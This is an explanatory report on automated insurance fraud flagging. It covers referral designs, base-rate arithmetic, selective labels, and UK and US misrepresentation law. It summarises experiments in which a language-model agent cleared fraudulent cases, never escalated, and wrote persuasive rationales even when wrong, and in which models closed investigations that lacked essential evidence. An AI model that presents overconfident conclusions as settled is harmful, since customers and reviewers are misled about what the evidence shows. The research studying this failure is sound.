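# Human decisions in automated insurance fraud flagging: referral-only screening, honest error and material misrepresentation

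## How an application or claim comes to be flagged

Insurance fraud detection separates the applications and claims that an insurer can accept as they stand from those that someone should look into. Software now does much of the first sorting. It compares a customer's statements with other records, documents or images, and a difference between them is called a mismatch. A rule or model flags a case that needs a closer look. Referral means passing the flagged case to a person, often in the insurer's special investigation unit (SIU), which investigates suspected fraud.

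A mismatch can come from a lie, a lapse of memory or a mistake in the other record. The customer may face anything from a few days' delay to a cancelled policy and a warning to other insurers, so it matters a good deal what happens between the flag and the decision, and who decides.

### What the insurer has to take on trust

Customers know things about their houses, their driving and their health that the insurer does not. Kurz (2025), in *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers*, calls this imbalance structural. Customers' private information about how risky they are leads to adverse selection, and their private information about how they behave once covered leads to moral hazard. An insurer would spend much of the premium if it inspected every house and checked every loss in person, so it asks customers for the information instead.

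An insurer first asks for information at the application. A household insurer may ask about the age of the building, the type of locks, any earlier claims and whether anyone runs a business from the address, and it uses the answers to decide whether to offer cover and at what price. It asks again at the claim, when the customer describes what happened, when, and what was lost. The insurer may not check an application answer until then, so a claim for a burst pipe can lead it to check something the customer said two years earlier.

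People make false statements both when applying for insurance and when claiming on it. The Association of British Insurers (ABI), a trade body, defines application fraud as deliberately misrepresenting or withholding information to get cover or a lower premium. According to LBC's *Insurance fraudsters ‘eyeing bigger payouts with average bogus claim at £14,300’*, the ABI reported that insurers stopped £1.8 billion of such applications in 2025 and detected £1.34 billion of fraudulent claims. The two sums are not directly comparable, because a rejected application has not yet led to any loss. Professional Security's *Fraud round-up* reports that detected application fraud cases rose by 24% in the year.

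### One household claim, from notification to outcome

In an invented case, a homeowner phones on a Monday to report that a pipe burst over the weekend and ruined a carpet, a laptop and a watch. The claims handler enters the details, and the homeowner sends photographs, a plumber's invoice and a receipt for the watch.

The software then breaks the file into items that it can match with other data. Zurich (2025) described this stage when it introduced a platform from Quantexa, a data-analytics company, for its UK claims. The platform identifies the people, addresses, businesses and solicitors connected with a claim, maps them, and highlights other claims, policies and warnings linked to any of them. It checks the Claims and Underwriting Exchange (CUE), which holds details of claims made with other insurers, the Insurance Fraud Register, which holds the industry's fraud intelligence, and the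 company records at Companies House. In TechRadar's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'*, Zurich's head of claims fraud also names the credit-reference agency Equifax as a source. Zurich was thinking mainly of commercial and public-sector customers, but a household claim would go through much the same steps.

The homeowner's application does not match her CUE record. She answered that she had made no claims in the past five years, but CUE lists a water-damage claim from three years ago at a former address.

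Insurers pay for damage to cars and properties based on submitted images, as Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) notes, so a photograph often replaces an inspection. Software can test an image for signs of editing and search for the same image in earlier claims. Verisk, a US company that sells such checks, says in its marketing material *The democratization of fraud* that its shared database holds more than 600 million images from different insurers.

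Some insurers also analyse customers' voices. Ageas UK introduced Clearspeed's software for household claims in August 2026, a month after introducing it for motor claims. Customers answer a short automated series of yes/no questions, and the software analyses the sound of their answers for signs of risk and of AI-generated speech. Clearspeed's announcement (2026) gives no accuracy figure for the software.

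A model may then combine the signals into a fraud score, which ranks cases by how much they resemble past cases labelled suspicious or fraudulent. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100 and the insurer has set its threshold at 70. A burst pipe claim that scores 74 would be flagged. Lowering the threshold to 60 would flag more fraud but also more honest customers, while raising it to 90 would leave investigators with fewer cases to read and cause them to miss more fraud.

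On Zurich's platform, the claims handler sees a guidance rating with risk scenarios and decides whether to refer the claim to the fraud team. An insurer can instead send every claim above a threshold straight to the SIU's queue. In a referral-only design, the software may flag and refer a case but may not decline, reduce, cancel or report it.

The reviewer looks at the old claim and the photographs in the file and works out what is still missing. Malinga (2026) reports in *AI helps Discovery Life thwart fraudulent claims* that Discovery Life, a South African life insurer, may then conduct a site visit, check with the treating doctor or refer the case to a medical panel. For a burst pipe, an insurer would more likely send a loss adjuster and call the plumber.

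From here the insurer can take several courses, sometimes more than one with the same customer:

- It pays the claim. Where the software finds nothing, this can happen fast, and Zurich uses a clean rating to speed claims through.
- It asks for more documents, such as a bank statement that shows the purchase of the watch.
- It interviews the customer.
- It refuses the claim or pays only part of it.
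- It avoids the policy (US lawyers speak of rescission), which means treating the policy as if it had never existed because of a misrepresentation.
- It reports the customer to the authorities. The City of London Police has a department for insurance fraud.
- It enters a fraud marker in a shared database, which warns other insurers about the person.

The last four are adverse decisions, meaning they leave the customer worse off. A claim can also end without a decision by the insurer if the customer withdraws it. Clearspeed lists more withdrawals among the results of the Ageas pilot. A customer who withdraws may be a fraudster who became afraid of being caught or an honest person who found the process too much trouble, and once the claim is gone the insurer has little reason to find out which.

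### What produces the flag

Several kinds of tool could have flagged the burst pipe claim, and an insurer can use several at once. The simplest is a fixed rule. A person writes a condition, such as a claim within thirty days of the policy's start, and the system flags every case that meets it.

A supervised model learns from past cases that people have labelled, and it scores a new case by how closely it resembles them. Kurz notes that supervised learning dominates the insurance industry's operational uses of AI, including fraud detection. Anomaly detection needs no labels and flags unusual cases, such as a repair bill far higher than others for the same job.

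Network analysis finds links between cases, so insurers use it against organised rings. Six claims from apparent strangers may each look ordinary until the software finds the same phone number on all of them.

A language-model agent is a program that uses the kind of model behind chatbots to carry out a series of steps. It might read the claim file, query a database, compare the results and draft a note on why the case looks doubtful. Many uses of language models are narrower. Malinga reports that Discovery Life uses generative AI to extract information from scanned documents for other models and human assessors to use. The reinsurer Swiss Re's ClaimsGenAI produced over 1,000 fraud alerts in its first year, according to the news site PYMNTS, but that count does not show how many were correct.

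### How widely insurers use these tools

The most detailed figures come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of US state insurance regulators, which surveyed insurers one line of business at a time. Its overview, *Artificial Intelligence*, last updated in April 2026, lists the main results. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) explains which models each survey counted.

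| Line of business | Published | Insurers responding | Use AI, plan to use it or plan to explore it | Generalized linear models counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private car | December 2022 | 193 | 88% | No |
| Home | August 2023 | 194 | 70% | No |
| Life | December 2023 | 161 | 58% | Yes |
| Health | May 2025 | 93 | 92% | Yes |

These percentages overstate actual use because they include insurers that only plan to explore AI. The lines are also hard to compare, because generalized linear models are an older, simpler family of statistical model that many insurers already had. The samples lean towards big companies, too. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey* reports that the car survey covered only insurers with more than $75 million of premium in 2020.

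Gaffney (2023) found in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* that 42% of the home insurers surveyed used AI to detect fraud, mostly to refer claims for further investigation. Twenty-six of them used it to look for organised crime rings. According to Humphreys, 70% of health insurers have AI fraud detection in production.

The NAIC also asked companies how far their models automated decisions. An automated model acts without human intervention. An augmenting model suggests an answer to the person who decides, and a supporting model supplies information without suggesting an answer. In home insurance, most of the models that referred claims for investigation were augmenting, and the other fraud models were a mix of augmenting and supporting. Few claims models went further toward automation. Two companies used AI to determine settlement amounts, and a couple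 were researching its use for approving and denying claims.

In underwriting, the stage at which an insurer assesses an application, about half of the models were automated, a third were supporting and a sixth augmenting. Insurers mainly used them to automate denials, to inform denials made by people, and to check the characteristics of the policy. On these figures, which are now more than three years old, homeowners seem to have been more likely to face a decision made without human involvement when applying than when claiming.

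The health survey also shows automation at the claims stage, mostly in ways that favour the customer. In individual health cover, 38 companies reported AI that detects and refers potentially fraudulent claims, and 29 reported automatic decisions on non-fraudulent ones.

A mismatch can come from a wrong record. Gaffney reports that a little over 40% of the home insurers that answered the question let customers challenge or correct the data behind fraud detection outside the process that federal credit-reporting law requires. Many insurers did not answer.

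The evidence for Europe is more limited. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's supervisory body for the sector, surveyed insurers in June 2023. Its *Report on the Digitalisation of the European Insurance Sector* (2024) found that half of the non-life respondents and 24% of the life respondents used AI. EIOPA's latest survey, published in February (EIOPA, 2026), covers only generative AI. Nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers in 25 countries used it, most of them at the proof-of-concept stage, and 64% of the uses were back-office tools, such as those that extract data from invoices or medical reports.

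DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that AI agents made up only 84 of the 957 uses insurers listed, mostly at an early stage, and that wider adoption in claims, underwriting and fraud detection is expected in three to five years. Mitton and Smith's *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (2026) concludes from the same survey that insurers keep a human in the loop as a core principle and have limited appetite for letting agents act on their own. The survey excludes older scoring models and the UK, so it doesn't show how many European insurers score claims for fraud today.

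### False evidence made with AI

Insurers' main stated reason for buying more detection is that evidence has become easier to fake. Zurich's UK head of fraud has described software that can add false impact damage or a broken window to a picture of a building. He found altered images most common in motor claims, where fraudsters take a photograph of a written-off car from a salvage agent's website and put another registration number on it. For household claims, Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* mentions AI-altered images of damaged watches.

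Estimates of how much fraud there is vary by source, and nearly all come from insurers or from companies that sell detection. Simms (2026) reported on 5 November, in *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims*, that Zurich UK had counted 4,359 fraudulent claims over twelve months across casualty, motor and property. Its count for 2024 was 4,049 claims worth £94.79 million. The new analysis, made with Quantexa, attributes one in five fake claims to AI, but TechRadar describes this figure inconsistently, once as the share of fake claims that AI was behind and once as the share in which generative AI fabricated the supporting evidence. Analytics and AI accounted for £17.9 million of the £109.3 million that Zurich detected, or about 16%.

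A different 20% figure comes from *How Zurich is detecting 20% more claims fraud* (Hughes, 2026), which reported on 17 November that detection in Zurich's motor and casualty fraud operations had risen by about a fifth after the insurer introduced the Quantexa platform. If an insurer finds more fraud because it has better tools, a record total is weak evidence that customers have become more dishonest.

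Aviva detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025. That total covers suspect claims of all kinds and, according to eWEEK's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026), includes brands acquired from Direct Line. The machine-written summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026) attributes the whole sum to AI fakery, which eWEEK's account does not support. Admiral reported a 71% rise in detected fraud for the same year, to £86.8 million across motor, home and travel, and that figure also covers far more than doctored pictures.

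In the United States, Verisk surveyed 300 claims professionals for its 2026 study. Of these, 99% said they had encountered manipulated documents, and 57% did not feel very confident of detecting them at scale. The 99% figure does not show how many claims contain manipulated documents.

The ABI's national totals show that detected fraudulent claims fell by 2.7% in 2025, to 93,900, while their value rose by 14%. In property insurance, the number fell by 6.2% to 17,700 and the average value reached a record £11,400. Exaggerated loss, which doesn't require AI, remained the most common type, with 26,900 cases. Contrived incidents and losses, where fabricated evidence would matter more, rose by 30% to about 5,600. These totals are only a partial check on the use of AI in fraud, because they exclude fakes that British insurers failed to detect.

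## What a flag shows, and what it leaves open

The homeowner with the burst pipe gave an answer about past claims that does not match her CUE record. Concluding from that mismatch that she lied takes three more steps: a suspicion, a finding that her answer was false, and a finding that she meant to deceive. People often confuse these steps, partly because they call all of them fraud.

### From a mismatch to a finding of intent

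Detecting a mismatch takes only two records and a rule for comparing them. Here the CUE entry could be wrong. The old claim may have been her flatmate's, or she may have phoned to ask whether her policy covered a leak, and the old insurer may have logged the call as a claim.

Suspicion requires some reason to think dishonesty is likely enough to be worth an investigator's time. One such reason would be that a claimant bought her policy nine days before a pipe burst. The timing would justify asking her questions, but she could still be entirely honest.

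To find that her answer was false, the insurer needs better evidence than the entry that raised the flag. It could get the former insurer's file and check whose claim it was. It should also reread its own question, because if the form asked only about claims at her present address, her answer was correct.

To find that she meant to deceive, the insurer needs evidence of what she knew and intended when she answered. Suppose she had declared the old claim on a price-comparison site, seen the quote, gone back and deleted it. That would be strong evidence. The bare omission of a small claim from three years ago fits a lapse of memory about as well as it fits a lie, and a false statement made without intent to deceive is an honest error. (The legal tests of intent and carelessness differ between applications and claims.)

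*InsClaimBench* (2026), a test from Fudan and Nanjing universities of how language models handle insurance claims, divides disclosure in much the same way. Its example has separate judgments on whether the customer disclosed truthfully, whether an omission was intentional or grossly negligent, whether it affected underwriting, and whether the insurer already knew. The British government takes a similar position on matching data between public bodies. According to the Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative privacy notice additional information*, nobody can assume fraud, error or any other explanation until someone has investigated, and this "requires human intervention and decision-making".

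A flagged claim often has more innocent explanations than it first appears to. *From Data to Wisdom* (Eduardo, 2026) describes an invented medical claim in which a provider bills $1,200 for a procedure for which the insurer normally allows $400. The difference could come from a billing error, a different procedure, several units of the same one, or a provider outside the insurer's network. The software may also have misread the scanned invoice, picked the wrong billing code and compared the bill with the wrong price. Older text-recognition software tends to produce visible garbage when it fails, but newer vision-language models can produce fluent words or amounts that are not on the page, which a reviewer would find much harder to spot.

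Evidence of intent usually comes from outside the original mismatch. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) describes a customer of Fremtind, one of Norway's largest insurers, who claimed about $90,000 for goods stolen in a burglary. The damage to the door did not look like forced entry, so the company opened a fraud investigation. It found that someone had reported identical items stolen before and that several of the goods had been advertised for sale online. Most of the claimed goods had no purchase documents. The customer said many were gifts but would not let Fremtind contact the people who gave them. An outside locksmith concluded the door damage was fabricated.

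The missing receipts alone would have been weak evidence, since few people keep receipts for presents. The locksmith's conclusion is much stronger evidence because a faked break-in is hard to explain as an honest mistake. Fremtind refused the claim and reported the customer to the police.

### How often a flag is right

Even a good model can be wrong about most of the people it flags, because so few claims are fraudulent. The base rate is the share of cases that are fraudulent before any screening, and a false positive is an honest case that is flagged.

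In a hypothetical example, an insurer receives 100,000 claims, and its model flags 80% of the fraudulent ones and 2% of the honest ones.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,000 | 500 |
| Honest claims | 99,000 | 99,500 |
| Right flags (80% of fraudulent claims) | 800 | 400 |
| Wrong flags (2% of honest claims) | 1,980 | 1,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 29% | about 17% |

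With a base rate of fraud *p*, a detection rate *d* and a false positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). This may be easier to follow in odds. If a system flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 2% of honest ones, a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 40. With a base rate of 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 40:99, so a flagged claim is still more likely to be honest than fraudulent.

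The flag is still useful for deciding which claims to review first, because 29% of flagged claims are fraudulent, compared with only about 0.2% of unflagged claims. But it is a bad reason to refuse a claim, since an insurer that automatically refused every flagged claim would turn away nearly 2,000 honest customers to stop 800 dishonest ones.

The lower base rate is realistic for some insurers. Malinga reports that fraud makes up less than 0.5% of claims at Discovery Life, which handles over 9,000 claims a month. If the invented model screened 9,000 claims at a base rate of 0.5%, it would produce about 36 correct flags and 179 false ones each month. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.4% for half of its flags to be correct.

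A vendor's test can make the same model look better than it is. If half the claims in the test sample are fraudulent and half are honest, about 98% of the model's flags will be right, but that figure is higher only because the sample contains a larger proportion of fraud.

Published figures from money-laundering detection, which has a similar problem, vary widely. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a baseline of fixed rules found 78% of the truly suspicious alerts, but only 18% of the alerts it escalated were suspicious. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports that a new system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money, raised the yield of alerts from 61% to over 89%. So a low share of correct flags isn't inevitable, and an insurer ought to measure its own rate.

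A second flag on the same claim can be strong further evidence of fraud if it rests on separate information. Two independent flags of the strength assumed here would raise the chance of fraud from 1% to about 94%. But a rule that flags claims made soon after a policy starts is not independent of a score that already includes the start date, so treating them as two separate flags would count the same fact twice.

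### What the model learned from

These calculations assume that someone knows which claims are fraudulent, but an insurer can know this with any confidence only for the claims it has investigated. A supervised model therefore learns from cases that somebody once thought worth investigating, and it picks up the patterns that made people suspicious as well as the patterns of fraud.

The Fremtind study shows how this happens. Goldar and colleagues used claims from January 2020 to December 2025 to train models that rank new claims for review. Their main target was money laundering through insurance, and they used the company's fraud cases as extra training material. Fremtind resolves 99.9% of claims without investigation and treats them as legitimate. The rest end up in one of these categories:

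| Label | What the company concluded | Claims in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | No investigation, or an investigation that dispelled the suspicion | About 2,500,000 |
| Fraud investigation | Strong suspicion, but not enough evidence for a police report | 1,800 |
| Fraud | Enough evidence for a police report | 1,582 |
| Laundering | A suspicious activity report to the authorities and a refused claim | 148 |

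More cases ended in strong suspicion without enough evidence than in a police report for fraud. Presumably some of the 1,800 customers committed fraud and some did not, but nobody knows the proportions. The money laundering label is also uncertain. Fremtind refused all 148 claims with that label, including some where it had closed the fraud investigation for lack of evidence. Goldar and colleagues found no prosecution for money laundering in publicly available court records.

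They then trained one model on the laundering cases alone, another on the four categories separately, and a third on every investigated claim in the table as a single group. The third did best. When reviewers could look only at the top 2–6% of claims, it captured about 65% of the laundering cases, compared with 53% for the model trained on laundering alone. A random selection would have captured about 4%.

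That result is useful for an insurer with few investigators. But the score is hard to read as a probability of fraud, because the best model had learned to recognise claims like those that Fremtind's staff had chosen to investigate. A small number of experienced handlers make most of those choices. Staff also used the "fraud investigation" code more often over the years, and the number of investigated claims may have changed with staffing, regulatory pressure and investigators' priorities. Goldar and colleagues removed some legitimate claims from periods with few investigations, so that the model would be less likely to learn these changes instead of signs of fraud.

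Most claims near the top of such a ranking would still be ordinary. The top 4% of 2.5 million claims is 100,000 claims. Even if all 3,530 claims in the three investigated categories were in that group, they would make up only 3.5% of it.

The study is unclear about how it treated claims that investigators looked into and cleared. According to the label key, they count as legitimate, but according to the data description, that category contains only claims that were never investigated. A model trained without the cleared claims has no examples of claims that looked suspicious but turned out to be honest.

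Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. Medicine has a closely related problem, verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients receive the definitive test. In insurance, the bias can reinforce itself. If the model ranks a certain type of claim low, the insurer never investigates it, finds no fraud there, and trains the next version of the model on another year of apparently honest examples.

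Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated how an insurer learns from the claims it investigates. In their model, the probability of fraud depends on a weighted sum of a claim's characteristics, and the insurer updates its estimates of the weights after each investigation. They compared the usual method, always investigating the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud, with drawing claims at random in proportion to that probability. The simulations suggest that the usual method can fail to reach the true weights even as cases accumulate, while the randomised method appears to reach them.

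The remedy is simple but harder to apply, because the insurer must occasionally investigate customers it has little reason to suspect. The evidence for it so far comes from simulations, and part of the theory is still a conjecture. But an insurer that never checks low-scoring claims can't tell how much fraud it misses, or how far its labels reflect its own habits.

### An agent that investigates

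A language-model agent could in principle do more than a fraud score by gathering evidence on a doubtful case and weighing it as an investigator would. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, July 2026) describes an experiment testing whether such an agent improves on the score.

Sharma used PaySim, a synthetic dataset of 6.4 million mobile-money transactions, of which 0.129% are fraudulent. A conventional classifier scored the transactions, and the agent, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B, received 60 cases with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them fraudulent. For each case, it could look up the transaction, the score and the main reasons for it, the accounts' links to other accounts, and the distance to similar cases already labelled fraudulent or legitimate. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and write a rationale.

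The agent got 39 of the 60 cases right (65.0%). Labelling every case with a classifier score of at least 0.5 as fraudulent got 43 right (71.7%). The agent departed from that verdict eight times, correcting two of the classifier's 17 mistakes and adding six new ones.

In all eight changes, the agent cleared a transaction that the classifier had called fraudulent, because it lay closer to a legitimate reference case than to a fraudulent one. In one case, an account that had received money from nine senders took in a cash-out of 411,566.70. The agent noted that the senders might be suspicious but still cleared the transaction, which was fraudulent. The agent never chose "escalate". Its rationales were coherent even when it was wrong, so a reviewer could not have relied on the quality of the writing to spot errors.

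Sixty cases are too few to show that agents make fraud decisions worse. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time. Sharma ran one older model once, with one prompt, on synthetic payments unrelated to insurance. The agent also had no independent evidence, because its tools drew on the same data as the classifier. The experiment is more useful as a warning against treating a well-written rationale as proof than as a measurement of what agents can do.

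*InsClaimBench*, a newer test from October 2026, gave 3,780 car, property and health claims to six stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models judged individual rules correctly up to 95% of the time, but decided correctly whether to pay in only 74–80% of cases. Four claims experts averaged 96.8% on a sample. The models did worst at identifying the event and its cause. The benchmark tests claims handling, not fraud detection, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the case files so that the evidence settles each question, which is often not true of real files on suspected fraud.

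*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested that harder situation using official investigations of accidents and vehicle defects. Some ended with the cause undetermined, and a good investigator should leave those cases open. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right cause in 84% of cases but closed 17 of the 41 that the official reports had left undetermined. When the researchers removed the evidence that a conclusion rested on, the model still closed 93% of the cases.

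GPT-6 Sol did much better, closing 35% of the cases after the same removal, against 83% when the researchers removed other evidence. The comparison favours GPT-6 Sol, because it chose which evidence counted as essential. Still, the difference between the two models suggests that models can get better at leaving a case open when essential evidence is missing. Bi and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on worked investigations, and by their main measure the share of its answers that overstated the evidence fell from 97% to 35%.

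### Could a better model infer intent?

A supporter of automation could reply that all this describes weak models with poor data. Investigators can't observe intent directly either. They infer it from timing, motive, contradictions and documents, and a model with access to more of this evidence could do so faster and more consistently. Human judgment may not be very accurate. Goldar and colleagues cite research on money laundering in banking in which experienced professionals did no better than novices when compared with court outcomes.

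An argument for human decisions that rests on today's error rates may not hold for long. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on the rules and exceptions of construction insurance. An earlier version of the paper reported that GPT-5.4 missed 2 of 58 scenarios, but by April 2026 the current GPT-5.4 got all 58 right, as did Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Better evidence helps as well. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, a language model's score rose from 0.41 to 0.62 when retrieved evidence and extra checks were added. The score combines the share of suspicious alerts the model finds with the share of its escalations that are right.

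The claim that a model can infer intent is stronger than the claim that it can detect fraud, and it needs a different test. Most fraud datasets compare fraudulent cases with ordinary ones. A test of intent should compare deliberate false statements with honest errors. Both produce mismatches, so a model can be excellent at finding mismatches without being able to tell the two apart. The labels would have to come from a source other than the insurer's own suspicion, such as court findings, credible admissions, or investigators who had not seen the model's score.

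Liu, He and colleagues (2026) show in *AuditFraudBench* that part of this is possible. They built a test of misleading company accounts from US Securities and Exchange Commission enforcement releases, so its labels rest on a regulator's conclusions. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models they tested still performed poorly. Enforcement cases are also a selected group, and corporate accounts are very different from household claims.

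The test would also need cases drawn from all claims, including unflagged ones, with fraud as rare as it is in practice. When the model gives an 80% chance of deceit, about 80% of those cases should involve deceit, both for customers who write poorly or speak through an interpreter and for everyone else. The model should lower its estimate when the researchers remove the evidence of deceit. Sharma's data illustrate the need for such checks, because a quirk of the simulator gave the classifier a nearly perfect result until Sharma removed the fields that revealed it.

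Fraudsters would adapt to any model that insurers relied on, so tests should include attempts to fool the model and compare its judgments with those of experienced investigators on the same files. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) finds that current evaluations largely omit human-centred and adversarial tests. The evaluation of one system it reviews used 500 card-fraud investigations and focused on recovered evidence, logical consistency and the amount of text processed.

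A homeowner who forgot an old claim and one who hid it may leave identical files, and even a better model must give both the same score if it is given only the file. More data helps only if it differs between the two, as the deleted answer on the comparison site would, and an insurer may have to go and get it. In the Norwegian burglary case, the story about the gifts came out because someone asked the customer why there were no receipts.

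## False answers on an application: error, carelessness and material misrepresentation

In the UK, a homeowner who forgot to declare a past claim might lose part of her payout or none of it, while one who hid a past claim could lose the whole payout. In New York, an insurer may be able to rescind the policy in either case.

To use an answer against a customer, an insurer generally has to show that the answer was false and material, and that the insurer relied on it. A false answer is material if the truth would have changed the insurer's decision, and an insurer relies on an answer if it acts on it. Under many laws the customer's state of mind also matters, and the laws differ most on this point.

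### What makes an answer false

An answer is false if it doesn't match the facts the question covers. The burst-pipe homeowner's "no" was false if the question covered all her recent claims, but not if it covered only claims on her present home.

The wording of questions can also affect answers on health forms. Managed Healthcare Executive's *The problems exposed in California reveal the need for focus* points out that applicants may answer differently when asked about frequent or chronic and severe headaches than when asked whether they ever have headaches.

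Courts sometimes decide a case on the wording of the question alone. In *Danbury Insurance Company v. Jason Ginnetti* (2004), a Connecticut homeowner with two large dogs had signed a form with the answer "No" to a question about "any animals or exotic pets". He argued that a reasonable reader could think the question excluded ordinary pets. The judge agreed that the insurer could have asked it more clearly, but held that no reasonable applicant would think it excluded dogs. In a Vermont case, according to FindLaw's *Second Circuit Rejects Insurance Company's Attempt to Invalidate Insurance Contract*, a federal appeals court found the insurer's question ambiguous, read it in the applicant's favour and concluded that his "no" was not a misrepresentation.

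Under UK law, an incomplete statement can be a misrepresentation even if it is literally true, as the law firm CMS notes in *Consumer Insurance Act 2012* (2023). A customer's silence can also be a misrepresentation if the insurer asks her to confirm or correct her earlier details and she doesn't reply.

### What the insurer would have done with the truth

The tests of materiality are similar but can give different results. Under the UK's *Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012*, the insurer must show that without the misrepresentation it would have refused the policy or offered it only on different terms. Under section 3105 of New York's Insurance Law (New York State Senate's *Representations by the insured*, 2014), a misrepresentation is material only if the insurer would have refused "such contract" had it known the truth. FindLaw lists this wording as current on 1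 January 2026.

Suppose the homeowner's insurer would still have covered her but charged £500 a year instead of £400. Her omission is material under the UK test, but the result under New York's test depends on whether a policy at a higher price counts as the same contract.

Insurers usually prove materiality with their own underwriting rules. New York Appellate Digest's *Even an Innocent Material Mistake on an Insurance Application Renders the Policy* (2017) describes a homeowner who had declared his house a two-family home, though it was built as a three-family one. The insurer's guidelines showed that it did not cover three-family houses, and he lost the case. Barclay Damon's *Policy Void for Innocent Material Misrepresentation in Application* (2008) reports a case in which the false answer concerned past losses. The president of the insurer, Utica First, described its minimum guidelines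 on prior losses and swore that it would not have issued the policy had it known the customer's true history.

Courts don't have to accept an insurer's claim that it would have refused the applicant, since it has an obvious interest in saying so. New York courts may consider how the insurer treated similar risks. In California, the notes to the state's model jury instruction quote a 1973 decision, *Thompson v. Occidental Life*, under which jurors may disbelieve an insurer's agents who testify after the loss that they would have turned the applicant down (Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2308. Affirmative Defense*, 2025). According to the same notes, California courts assess materiality by the effect on the insurer in question, not on a reasonable insurer.

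Sometimes no rule shows what the insurer would have done if the applicant had answered honestly. In another Connecticut dog case, the insurer sent a second questionnaire to anyone who declared an animal, and used the replies to decide whether to offer cover and at what price. Judge Dooley (2023), in *Providence Mutual Fire Ins. Co. v. Antonio Laires*, did not have to work out what the insurer would have decided after an honest "yes", because the customer accepted that it would not have issued his policy on the same terms.

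Jurisdictions differ on whether an insurer's asking a question makes the answer material. Connecticut courts treat anything the insurer asked about as conclusively material, and in California a specific question is usually enough to establish materiality. A UK insurer must still show what it would have done if the answer had been accurate.

Reliance usually gets less attention, but it matters if the insurer already knew the truth. An insurer that found the old claim in the CUE database, priced the policy anyway and objected only after the pipe burst would struggle to show that her answer had misled it. An insurer that could have looked but didn't is generally in a better position. In *Old Line Life Ins. Co. v. Superior Court* (1991), a smoker had denied smoking on her life insurance application, and a California court rejected the argument that the insurer had given up its right to the truth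 by not investigating. California makes an exception for car insurers, which can't use rescission as a defence against an injured third party if they never reasonably investigated whether the driver was insurable.

The rule letting insurers wait was easier to justify when checking an application meant writing to a doctor or another company. When software can check a claims database in seconds, an insurer that collects premiums for two years and checks only after a loss has chosen to leave the customer with cover that may turn out to be worthless. The rule still protects insurers from applicants who lie about things that aren't in any database.

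A false answer can affect a claim even if it has nothing to do with the loss. California insurers don't have to show a causal link between the two, and the UK Act's remedies don't depend on one either. A homeowner who failed to declare a past theft could therefore lose money on a claim for a burst pipe. The reasoning is that the insurer agreed to carry the whole risk on the basis of the answer.

### Reasonable care and the UK remedies

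The 2012 Act covers policies that individuals buy wholly or mainly for purposes unrelated to their work. It came into force on 6 April 2013, after the Law Commission's *Consumer Insurance Law* recommended reform. The old law required customers to disclose material facts, so they had to work out what an insurer would consider important. They now have to take reasonable care not to make a misrepresentation. Parliament removed some older provisions on good faith from the Act in 2016 but kept this duty and the remedies for breaching it.

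A court considers all the circumstances when deciding whether a customer took reasonable care. These circumstances include the type of policy and its target market, the insurer's explanations and publicity, how clear and specific its questions were, and whether an agent acted for the customer. The standard is that of a reasonable consumer, but the court must also take into account anything particular about the customer that the insurer knew or ought to have known, such as a recent head injury. A dishonest misrepresentation always shows a lack of reasonable care.

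If the customer took reasonable care, the insurer has no remedy, even if her answer was false and a true one would have changed the price. If she did not take reasonable care, and the insurer shows that the answer made a difference to the contract, the misrepresentation is a "qualifying" one. The Act divides these into careless ones and deliberate or reckless ones.

A misrepresentation is deliberate or reckless if it meets two conditions. First, the customer knew that it was untrue or misleading, or did not care whether it was. Second, she knew that the matter was relevant to the insurer, or did not care whether it was. Any other misrepresentation is careless. So a customer who left out an old claim because she believed that insurers ignore claims at former addresses would not meet the second condition, even though she knew the claim existed.

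The insurer must prove that a misrepresentation was deliberate or reckless, but two presumptions help it. Unless someone shows otherwise, the court presumes that the customer had the knowledge of a reasonable consumer, and that she knew a matter was relevant if the insurer asked a clear and specific question about it. If the insurer asked such a question about past claims, she would therefore need some evidence for her belief about former addresses. The second presumption does not cover whether she remembered the claim. A reasonable consumer would probably remember a large claim from last year, but perhaps not a small one from nearly five years ago.

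The remedies follow from these categories:

| The customer's conduct | What the insurer would have done with the truth | What it may do about a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Took reasonable care | Makes no difference | Nothing; it must pay in full |
| Careless | Charged a higher premium | Reduce the payment in proportion |
| Careless | Offered other terms, such as an exclusion | Treat the policy as if it had those terms |
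| Careless | Refused cover | Avoid the policy and refuse all claims, but return the premiums |
| Deliberate or reckless | Refused cover or offered it only on different terms | Avoid the policy, refuse all claims and keep the premiums, unless keeping them would be unfair |

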